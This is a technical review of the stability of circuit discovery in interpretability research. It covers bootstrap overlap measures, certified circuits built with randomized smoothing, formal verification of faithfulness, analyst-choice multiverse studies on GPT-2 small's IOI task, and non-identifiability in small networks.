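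Redundancy alone can't produce this variation, though. With unlimited prompts from the same distribution, a fixed search would return the same circuit every time, however many substitutes the model contained. Redundancy can give several edges similar scores, and sampling noise then determines which of them are included. A researcher can test this by repeating the bootstrap with more prompts. If the overlap rises towards 1, more data fixes the instability. Even with an overlap of 1, other circuits might be able to do the task.

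The scoring method adds to the instability as well. EAP-IG's averaged gradient can mislead when most of the change in an activation happens in one part of the path from the corrupted to the clean input, where the gradient may be far from average. Wu and colleagues propose a method called CEAP, which matches each gradient to the change that occurs at that step:

score = Σₖ (gradient at step *k*) × (change in the activation from step *k* to step *k* + 1).

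A comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG used four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, and measured how much the circuits from different sets overlapped in four models, the largest being Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some of the instability in circuits found with EAP-IG can therefore be avoided without extra prompts.

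### The 0.8 threshold

Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. Two 200-edge circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.8 each have about 22 edges that the other lacks. In the paper's bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit passes. On new datasets, three of the eight combinations pass and a fourth is at 0.80.

The researchers do not derive this threshold and defend it only as tentative. A justified threshold would depend on what the circuit is for. Someone naming the main attention heads might accept losing a quarter of the edges, but someone planning to edit the model at those edges might not accept losing a tenth. A certificate that a circuit will survive a stated number of edits to the dataset avoids an arbitrary cut-off on overlap, but it guarantees a narrower kind of stability.

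Only an enormous circuit would pass this check through size alone. Two random circuits that each contain a share *p* of the model's edges have an expected Jaccard index of roughly *p*/(2 − *p*). This is 0.005 for circuits with 1% of the edges and 0.33 for circuits with half of them, and it reaches 0.8 only when each circuit contains 89%. Chance overlap is therefore a minor concern for the sparse circuits that most papers report.

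Very small circuits have the opposite problem. Two seven-edge circuits that differ by a single edge share six of eight edges and score 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. A circuit needs at least ten edges to stay above 0.8 after one swap. The threshold is therefore hard to apply to many of the circuits in the study that proposed it.

A researcher can correct for size by comparing the overlap with its expected value for random circuits of the same sizes. Mahale made a similar comparison and found that circuits were more stable than chance. In *Circuit Condensation*, the IOI overlap of 0.53 was 205 times its chance value, while an overlap of 0.76 on the docstring task was only 45 times. The ratio makes the IOI circuits look more stable even though their raw overlap is lower, because the chance value gets very small for sparse circuits. The ratio therefore helps to rule out chance but can't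 replace the raw overlap. Researchers could also tune a circuit's size until it passed the stability check, so they should either fix the size beforehand or plot overlap against size, as Wu and colleagues do.

The more serious problem is that the Jaccard index counts all edges equally. Suppose a bootstrap produces 100 circuits of 200 edges each. In one case, the same 144 edges appear in every circuit and the other 56 change each time. In another, every circuit is a random choice of 200 edges from a pool of 278, so each edge appears about 72% of the time and none appears in all 100. The mean Jaccard index is about 0.56 in both cases, but only the first has a stable core of edges to report.

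*CIRCUS* (2026) extracted circuits under 25 configurations and found a core of edges that appeared in all of them. The core contained only 2.5% of the edges, but their mean influence was about 70 times that of edges that appeared once. Discarding everything outside the core would still be too strict, because edges that appeared in only some configurations accounted for 45% of the total influence. The correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was weak, at 0.29, and the analysis used only 20 prompts.

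A claim about something built from a circuit can be stable even when a claim about the circuit's edges is not. *CircuitSteer* (2026) turns circuits into *steering vectors*, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. With two independent samples of examples, the circuits for sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B had a Jaccard index of 0.58, but the steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Each vector averages over many features, so replacing a few edges hardly changes it.

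Méloux and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting describing a distribution over possible circuits, with the bootstrap circuits as a first approximation. The simplest way is to report how often each edge appears, which would distinguish the two researchers above and require no extra runs of the model.

Finally, a biased method can give stable but wrong results. Llama-3.2-1B's agreement circuit had an overlap of 0.80 on new datasets, right at the threshold, but it disagreed with the full model on 77% of the prompts. The circuits found with strong noise were also stable but performed poorly. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report the circuit error and its variation alongside the overlap, which would reveal the problem in both cases.

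However, they measured the error on the same prompts they used for discovery, which they describe as common practice. The prompts left out of each bootstrap dataset would provide a test set with little extra work. Even on new prompts, a low error doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues' cruder IOI circuit, which lacked the backup heads, scored better on faithfulness than their detailed one. A search that missed those heads on every run could still produce circuits that are stable and have low error.

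A low overlap is therefore more informative than a high one. It is a reason not to rely on the exact list of edges, while a high overlap doesn't show that those edges do what the researcher claims.

### When "circuit stability" describes the model

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses the term "circuit stability" differently, to mean how consistently a model relies on the same components across different parts of a task. That is a property of the model, whereas the bootstrap measures the stability of a researcher's estimate.

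Sun divides a task into subtasks and gives every edge a score for each one, equal to the average change in performance when the edge is ablated. There is no cut-off, so this "soft circuit" includes every edge in the model. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by score and computes *Spearman's ρ*, which is 1 when the rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. A model is ε-circuit stable if, for every way of dividing the task under consideration,

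average of ρ(c_s, c_s′) > ε,

where c_s and c_s′ are the soft circuits for two randomly chosen subtasks.

In one experiment, Sun gave Gemma-2-2B addition problems whose two numbers each had one to eight digits, which made 64 subtasks. Grouping subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five clusters. Problems with a longer first number were in a different cluster from those with a longer second number, though a model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition should treat them alike. Gemma was also more accurate when a six-digit number came before a three-digit one (63%) than when the order was reversed (41%).

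More data would not remove this kind of instability. With enough prompts, a researcher could estimate all 64 circuits precisely enough for each to pass the bootstrap test, but the circuits would still differ from one another. A small sample could also produce a different circuit for each subtask even if the model used one mechanism throughout. Before concluding that a model switches mechanisms, a researcher should check that circuits differ more between subtasks than between resamples of the same subtask.

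More stability in Sun's sense is not always better. Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, used different circuits for logical expressions with and without parentheses. When the expressions contained only "not", the parentheses didn't change the correct answer, but they lowered the model's performance by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the correct answer, so using different circuits was appropriate.

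The two meanings of "stable" nearly coincide in one of Sun's experiments. Questions about sport had no obvious subtasks, so Sun split the dataset into five random parts and found that circuits agreed more across the parts when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Sun acknowledges that random parts are not true subtasks and that the comparison in some sense measures variance. Researchers who call a circuit "stable" should therefore state whether they changed the sample or the kind of problem.

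## Certificates that guarantee a stable circuit

A bootstrap shows how much a circuit varied across the datasets the researcher drew. It can't rule out that swapping in a few unusual prompts would produce a different circuit, and nobody can rerun the search on every possible set of swaps. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee. Its method works with any circuit search and identifies the components that would still be selected after a limited number of *edits* to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example.

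### From noisy images to deleted prompts

The method adapts *randomized smoothing*, which researchers developed to protect image classifiers against small malicious changes. A program classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes a vote. If one label wins easily, a small change to the image can't overturn the result, because the noisy copies of the old and new images are too similar. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, restate the original theorem, in which the vote is safe against any change of size up to

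R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the amount of noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Fischer and colleagues applied the method to programs that label every pixel of an image. They added a threshold τ and left a pixel undecided if no label had a large enough majority.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) replaces the noise with random deletions to protect malware detectors, which read files as sequences of bytes. Random deletions alone are enough to guarantee stability against insertions and replacements as well as deletions.

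Anani and colleagues combine the two ideas. The dataset takes the place of the file, and the circuit's components take the place of the pixels:

1. Delete each example independently with probability p_del.
2. Run the circuit search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat both steps many times and count how often the search selects each component.
4. Mark a component "in" if its selection probability is above τ, "out" if its probability of being left out is above τ, and "undecided" otherwise.
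5. Report the components marked "in" as the certified circuit.

The selection probabilities are unknown, so Anani and colleagues estimate them. They use one batch of runs to guess whether each component is in or out of the circuit, then test the guesses on 1,000 fresh runs. A Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of marking even one component wrongly below 0.1%, but it also makes the test stricter than τ alone would. With τ = 0.9 and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the search would have to select an edge in about 950 of the 1,000 runs for it to be marked as in.

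As with the bootstrap, reusing saved scores makes the extra runs fast. On ResNet-101, an image classifier, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds this way, compared with about 17 minutes when the researchers repeated the whole search.

### How many edits the certificate covers

The number of edits, called the *certified radius*, is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. To see where this comes from, suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability p_del^r, a run deletes all of them, and then it sees the same data as it would have seen without the replacements. The edits can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p_del^r of the runs. If the search originally selected a component with probability μ, its probability afterwards is at least

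μ − 1 + p_del^r.

Huang and colleagues prove that this bound also covers additions and removals. The certified radius is the largest number of edits r for which the bound is at least one half when μ equals τ. With τ = 0.9 and p_del = 0.9, four edits leave a probability of at least 0.9 − 1 + 0.656 = 0.556. Five edits could lower it to 0.490, so the certified radius is four.

| Deletion probability | Prompts left from 1,000, on average | Edits certified at τ = 0.9 | Most edits at any τ |
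|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 400 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 50 | 68 |

The last column has a limit because τ can't exceed 1. Beyond that limit, the only way to certify more edits is to delete more data, which makes each run less reliable. The radius doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so nine edits are 9% of a dataset of 100 prompts but less than 0.1% of one with 10,000.

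### A gap between the theorem and its proof

Anani and colleagues' theorem states that every component marked "in" or "out" keeps its mark after up to r edits. They conclude that the certified circuit stays the same.

The theorem can't be true as written. If nine edits never changed a mark, a researcher could reapply the theorem to each newly edited dataset until no IOI prompts remained. Every possible dataset would then have to produce the same circuit.

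The proof shows the weaker result that a component stays on the same side of a simple majority, but a component needs a selection probability above τ to remain in the certified circuit. Suppose a search always selects an edge unless the data include a certain kind of awkward prompt. With one such prompt in the dataset and p_del = 0.95, the edge has a selection probability of 0.95 and passes at τ = 0.9. Adding two more lowers the probability to 0.95³, or 0.86, so the edge becomes undecided after two edits, although the certified radius is nine.

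When p_del is 0.95, the same bound guarantees a selection probability above 0.9 for at most two edits, even for an edge that the search selects in every run. A researcher can still report that the search would select every edge of the certified circuit in most runs after any nine edits. This claim is about the vote over many small subsets, so it doesn't guarantee that a single search on the whole edited dataset would select those edges.

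### What the bootstrap covers instead

With p_del at 0.9 or 0.95, each certification run leaves out about 90% or 95% of the prompts, while a bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the distinct prompts. An edge's average score has a standard error about 4.5 times as large over 5% of the prompts as over the full dataset. Edges near the cut-off will therefore often be undecided, even if a search on the full dataset would select them fairly consistently.

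The two checks also cover different changes. Turning 1,000 prompts into a typical bootstrap dataset takes about 370 replacements, far more than the nine edits in the certificate, so the bootstrap better indicates what would happen with a new sample of the same kind. But it only reuses the original prompts, so it can't show what a new and unusual prompt would do. The certificate covers any nine edits, including prompts chosen to do as much damage as possible.

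The bootstrap also describes the whole circuit, while the certificate doesn't cover undecided components. A certified circuit could be small because the search found few important edges or because most of the edges it found were unstable. Authors should report both the number of undecided components and the bootstrap overlap.

### Results on image models

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and GPT-2 small. The table gives the accuracy of the full model, an ordinary circuit and a certified one. Sizes are percentages of the components the search could choose from. For each circuit, they tried many sizes and reported the one with the highest accuracy.

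| Model and test data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ResNet-101, unfamiliar settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ResNet-101, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
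| ResNet-101, objects outside ImageNet's categories | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI with distractions | 98% | 99% | 100% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-2 small, harder IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, harder IOI with distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
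| GPT-2 small, greater-than with distractions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 56%" is the relative gain from 60% to 94% on the photographs chosen to fool classifiers. All the ResNet-101 results in the table use relevance, the scoring method that gave the largest gains in percentage points. The gains were 2 to 18 points with a method based on activations and 1 to 4 points with one based on ranks. Across all 15 combinations of method and dataset, the median gain was 5 points and the median reduction in size was 29%. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the highest accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points.

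The accuracy figures are easy to misread because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. Removing components also removes the evidence for other classes, so this way of testing probably explains how a circuit can be right on 94% of images when the full model is right on 7%.

Such a circuit isn't faithful in the usual sense either, because it must disagree with the full model on at least 87% of those images. Ordinary circuits have the same problem to a lesser degree. On the standard ImageNet photographs, the researchers also tested each circuit on the same images they had used to find it.

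There is better evidence that leaving out undecided components removes some irrelevant cues. For the class "digital watch", the certified neurons responded mostly to watch faces and dials, while the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues also built circuits from every neuron that appeared in more than half of the same 1,000 runs. The certified circuits did better than these on all five image datasets, so averaging over many runs doesn't explain the whole improvement.

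The image results have a certified radius of only one edit, because each class had 50 images and p_del was 0.6. With so few images, radii of 11 or more made the circuits much worse, since each run had at most about three images left. With 1,000 images per class, circuits with a radius of 59 outperformed the ordinary ones on every dataset.

Anani and colleagues also repeated the certification 40 times with new random deletions, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough to give a repeatable result for one dataset. It doesn't address the low overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under the bootstrap, which changes the dataset.

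### Results on GPT-2 small

On the three standard language tasks, both kinds of circuit answered every test prompt correctly, but the certified circuits were smaller, with 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on the harder version of IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. Distracting text made little difference to accuracy except on the harder IOI task, where the certified circuit scored 91% and the ordinary one 85%.

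These comparisons somewhat favour the certified circuits because, for each task, the researchers tried nine combinations of τ and p_del and reported the one that did best on the test prompts. The certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, far too many for a person to interpret one by one.

The larger radii raise a more serious problem. For greater-than and the harder IOI task, p_del was 0.99, which gave radii of 42 to 59 edits. But each task had only 100 prompts for the search, so a run kept one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs should have kept none. If the search selected nothing in those runs, no edge could appear in more than 63% of all runs, so none would reach even the lowest threshold, 0.85.

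The published circuits have edges, so the researchers must have handled the empty runs in some other way, which the paper doesn't explain. If they drew new deletions whenever a run was empty, the deletions were no longer independent and the formula for the radius doesn't directly apply. If the search fell back on a default set of edges, that default influenced the vote. The ordinary IOI result is less affected by this problem because it used p_del = 0.95, which leaves about five prompts per run and almost never leaves a run empty. Its radius is nine.

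### Certifying a fixed circuit over a region of inputs

A stable circuit may still reproduce the model's behaviour poorly. Researchers usually measure faithfulness, how closely a circuit matches the full model, on a finite set of examples, and a slightly different input could break the agreement. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead certify that a particular circuit stays close to the model over a continuous region of inputs.

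For a circuit C in a model G, the condition is

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region,

where f_C and f_G are the two outputs and δ is the permitted difference. The region might contain every image whose pixels differ from a given photograph by no more than a small amount. To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A *verifier*, a program that proves statements about neural networks, then tries to show that the outputs never differ by more than δ. The search starts with the full network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still meets the condition.

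Hadad and colleagues tested this on small networks for four image datasets. The method certifies every circuit it returns, whereas only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by checking sampled inputs met the condition over the whole region, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 convolutional filters instead of 16 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. But finding one took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for the search that checks sampled inputs.

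A second certificate covers the values used for ablation. The verifier checks the circuit against every set of values that the rest of the network could take over a region of inputs, instead of fixing the rest at zero or at its average. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. Such a certificate would be valuable for the IOI circuit, because its score reportedly changes a lot with the form of ablation.

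Hadad and colleagues also show that a search can stop too early if it removes one component at a time. Two components may cancel each other out, so that removing either breaks the circuit but removing both doesn't. They prove this can't happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they give conditions under which their two certificates together guarantee that condition. Ordinary faithfulness scores have no such guarantee. For example, Wang and colleagues' cruder IOI circuit matched the model better than their fuller one.

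The method can't yet be used on language models of any practical size, because verifiers can't handle them. Text is also harder to work with than images, because most points near a prompt's embeddings don't correspond to any words, whereas a slightly altered image is still an image. Asiaee's certificates work on GPT-2 small because they certify something weaker, the average fidelity over a stated distribution of interventions.

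### What a certified circuit can still get wrong

Neither certificate shows that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses. As with the bootstrap, a biased search can produce a circuit that is stable but wrong. Certification can remove a misleading cue only if some of the examples lack it. If every photograph of a watch included a wrist, the neurons for the wrist could be as stable as the neurons for the dial.

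Hadad and colleagues' certificate does tie the circuit to the model's outputs, but more than one circuit can match those outputs. In their toy example, a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. One circuit uses a component that computes x₂ directly. Another uses two components that compute x₁ and "x₁ and x₂ differ", which together determine x₂. Both circuits agree with the network on every possible input, but they describe different computations.

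Neither guarantee covers the explanation attached to a circuit. Anani and colleagues certify that a neuron belongs in the crocodile circuit, but the claim that it detects teeth comes from looking at the images that activate it. A researcher would have to test that claim separately, for example with the controls for specificity. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model.

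A certificate also applies only to one search method with one set of settings. Anani and colleagues used three scoring methods to produce certified circuits for the same ImageNet classes, and the most accurate circuits from each method contained 34%, 50% and 59% of the channels. *CIRCUS* found that changing only the pruning threshold changes the circuit, and certifying against more dataset edits doesn't prevent this.

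## Stability when a second analyst makes different choices

A second analyst could take the same model and the same prompts, choose another ablation or metric for equally good reasons, and report a different circuit.

The first warnings came from rescoring published circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two were the same. Some studies ablated whole components and others single edges. They also differed in the values they substituted, the word positions they covered, and whether they started from the clean prompt or the corrupted one.

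Wang and colleagues defined the IOI circuit by edges at particular word positions but tested it by ablating whole attention heads, which gave a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions, which most closely matches the original hypothesis, and the median score rose well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does. Ablating at every position lowered the score. Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.

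The score also depended on whether the analyst averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives substantially higher scores on IOI prompts.

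*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect of a similar choice on a copying task in five Pythia models. An evaluator can keep only the edges the search selected, or every outgoing edge of any component with a selected edge. The second option raised the accuracy of one set of edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer, compiled by Tracr, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the circuit works without the edge, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit needs the edge. Three search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they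 recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the circuit that is correct for the ablation the methods used.

Two analysts who use different ablations may both be right, because they are testing different things. For IOI, a circuit found with zero ablation should include the components that carry the information that a name comes next, while a circuit found with mean ablation can omit them because the mean activations preserve that information.

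### One task analysed 15,840 ways

Méloux and colleagues had already compared seven combinations of settings and found circuits that shared almost no edges. Mahale varied many more choices at once and also tracked what an analyst would have written at the end. Mahale's study used GPT-2 small, the IOI task and Miller and colleagues' software library. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale preregistered the analysis and drafted two abstracts beforehand, one for each possible outcome.

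A *specification* is one complete set of choices. The plan contained 18,480 specifications, covering seven discovery objectives (the quantities used to score edges). One objective crashed on the library's own standard task, and Mahale dropped it instead of repairing it, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the size threshold in 8,279 of these (52.3%), so only 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The main version gives the part of the model where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in its wording would have mixed with the variation between circuits.

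All nine possible statements appeared. The commonest, "early layers, distributed", covered 41.1% of the specifications, and "late layers, sparse" covered 28.5%. To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated how often two specifications drawn at random give different statements:

F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + … + n₉(n₉ − 1)] / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of specifications and n₁ to n₉ are the numbers that gave each statement. The result was 73.2%, well above the preregistered threshold of 20%. With nine statements, the highest possible value is about 89%.

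Mahale then recalculated the rate using only pairs that shared one of the choices:

| Choice held fixed | Options in the plan | Pairs that still disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 7 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption of the prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

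Mahale concludes that standardising a single choice would not solve the problem. That seems right, but a sensible standard would fix several choices together, and the table doesn't show how much disagreement would then remain. Ablation and corruption look like the best pair to try fixing together, because their interaction accounted for 78.8% of the variation in log circuit size, and size explains much of the disagreement.

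### When to accept a claim

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a circuit claim is stable enough to file. The analyst declares every specification a competent person could defend, runs them all, and calculates the share that produced the most common claim. That claim is acceptable at tolerance α if the share is at least 1 − α.

Suppose an analyst runs ten specifications and finds the behaviour in early layers in six, late layers in three and middle layers in one. The most common claim is supported by 60% of the specifications, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.2, which requires 80%. If the analyst had found the behaviour in early layers in eight and late layers in two, the claim would have passed, although 16 of the 45 possible pairs of specifications (36%) would have disagreed.

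In the real study, the most common claim covered 41.1%, so it failed at all three preregistered tolerances, which required 80%, 90% and 95%. Mahale also tried five other versions of the statement, some coarser and some finer. The highest coverage was 72.9%, for a version with only two possible claims.

The rule is useful because nobody has to decide which settings are correct. But a vague claim can pass it. For example, every specification would support the claim that the behaviour involves attention heads. The analyst also chooses which specifications to declare, and they all count equally, so adding ten variants of a favoured method would give that method more weight.

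The discarded specifications create a similar imbalance. Mahale's rule for choosing a circuit's size almost always produced a circuit when the metric was *comprehensiveness*, which measures the damage from removing the circuit. With the other three metrics, it produced one in only 22% to 37% of cases. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%. If the specifications that produced no circuit counted against the claim, the most common statement would cover only about 20% of the total. That would be harsh, because an analyst whose settings produced no circuit would probably change them before reporting anything.

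### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The study's median overlap of 4% of edges, measured by the Jaccard index, is weak evidence of real disagreement over which edges belong in a circuit. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and differences in size alone lower the index. With these sizes, the median would have been only 5% even if every smaller circuit had been contained in every larger one.

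The mean, 0.14, is more useful. It would have been about 0.29 if the circuits had all been nested in this way, so the analysts' choices did change which edges were in the circuit. But the median gives little support to Mahale's description of the circuits as "structurally near-disjoint".

Size affects the written claims too. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the disagreement rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. Removing the description of size from the statement as well left 27.1%, which is still above the preregistered threshold. As a null control, Mahale drew random circuits with the same sizes and put them through the same program:

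| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLPs in total. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all of them, so the program always produces the same statement and the random circuits agree perfectly. This makes the null uninformative for large circuits, and it is already close to uninformative at 500 edges.

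That empty agreement also reversed the overall comparison. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than the random ones (73.2% against 67.7%), because a random circuit of 1,000 edges always agrees with one of 10,000, while discovered circuits of those sizes can differ. At fixed size, the discovered circuits disagreed less often (27.5% against 42.3%). Mahale treats the second comparison as the fair one. It is fairer, but the discovered circuits' advantage comes entirely from circuits of up to 200 edges.

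The 27% figure also needs care, because almost 90% of the comparisons behind it are between pairs of 10-edge circuits or pairs of 10,000-edge circuits. It is therefore close to an average of 45% and zero. Neither group resembles a circuit anyone would publish. The 10,000-edge circuits contain almost a third of the model's edges, and the 10-edge circuits were right on only about 51% of the prompts, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two names.

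The row for 500 edges is probably the most relevant, because it falls within Hanna and colleagues' target of 1–2% of the edges. At that size, two specifications disagreed 43% of the time. This is much lower than the headline figure, but it would still fail the acceptance rule at every tolerance Mahale used, because at that rate the most common claim can't cover more than 76% of specifications.

The two most common statements may also contradict each other less than Mahale suggests. A small circuit might contain only the strongest edges, near the output, and a large one might add thousands of weaker edges from earlier layers. One analyst would then write "late layers" and the other "early layers" about overlapping parts of the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit runs through several stages, ending in the Name Mover Heads. A reader who saw only one of the statements would still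 be misled.

The evidence comes from one preprint by a single author, on one model and one task. The confidence intervals, such as 72.5% to 73.8% for the headline figure, apply only to this set of specifications and can't be used to predict results on another model. The grid also omits some defensible methods that the library doesn't include.

Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, using the same choices but three random seeds instead of five. The paper, dated 12 August 2026, describes the replication as not yet run, and no result seems to have appeared since.

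### Different edges, same computation

One objection is that all of these circuits may be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The disagreement would then show only which version each analyst happened to find, and would not cast doubt on what the model computes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the best evidence for this objection.

The study used a task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". The researchers built the sequences from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control that mixed all four. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three independent samples for each condition. The average Jaccard index between circuits from different bands ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model, and some edges appeared in the circuits of only one band. From these differences, a researcher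 could easily have concluded that the models handle rare and common tokens differently.

To test whether the edges found for only one band did something special for rare words, the researchers added them to the edges common to all five conditions. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition, which is evidence against a special role in handling rare words. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

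In a second test, which did not use the circuits, the researchers copied activations from a sequence in one band into a sequence in another and checked whether the model gave the answer from the first sequence. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and copying within a band worked no better than copying between bands.

To check that these tests do not always show circuits to be interchangeable, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between samples, but the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

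The researchers make a strong case that different edges alone don't show different mechanisms. Their study is weaker as an objection to Mahale, because they changed the inputs and kept the analyst's method mostly fixed. When they did change the method, the circuits were not interchangeable. At the same number of edges, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the larger models' accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered only 2% to 15%. The researchers suggest that ranking edges one by one can leave EAP-IG with a set that doesn't connect properly. An analyst using EAP-IG would have needed more edges to get a working circuit.

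Mahale's reply to the objection is that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether a prompt was answered correctly. Cohen's κ compares this with the agreement expected from their accuracies alone:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The result was 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of about 59.7%. Knowing which prompts one circuit got right therefore barely helps predict which the other got right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are "functionally uncorrelated".

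This reply is weaker than it sounds, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports a κ near zero for pairs of circuits from the same frequency band, even though those circuits worked almost equally well on each other's test data. Circuits that pass the transfer tests can therefore still have a low κ.

Differences in prompts may explain part of this. In Mahale's study, the random seed selects the prompts, and about nine in ten pairs of specifications differ in their seed or prompt variant. Mahale doesn't say whether both circuits in a pair were scored on the same prompts. If they were scored on different prompts, κ would be close to zero even for two identical circuits. The same problem could affect the same-band pairs in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, because each sample had its own test prompts.

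Many of Mahale's circuits also barely did the task. Two circuits that perform near chance will make unrelated errors even if they come from the same mechanism. A better test would be to take circuits that perform well under the same ablation, score them on identical prompts, and check whether each circuit's unique edges add anything beyond the shared core.

### If several explanations are valid

The acceptance rule assumes that competent analysts should reach the same claim, but a model may have several explanations that all meet the usual standards. This problem is called *non-identifiability*. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely.

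Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

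Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation. The researchers wrote down two ways to compute XOR and searched the network for places where each could be running. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and the search found 159 possible locations in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone.

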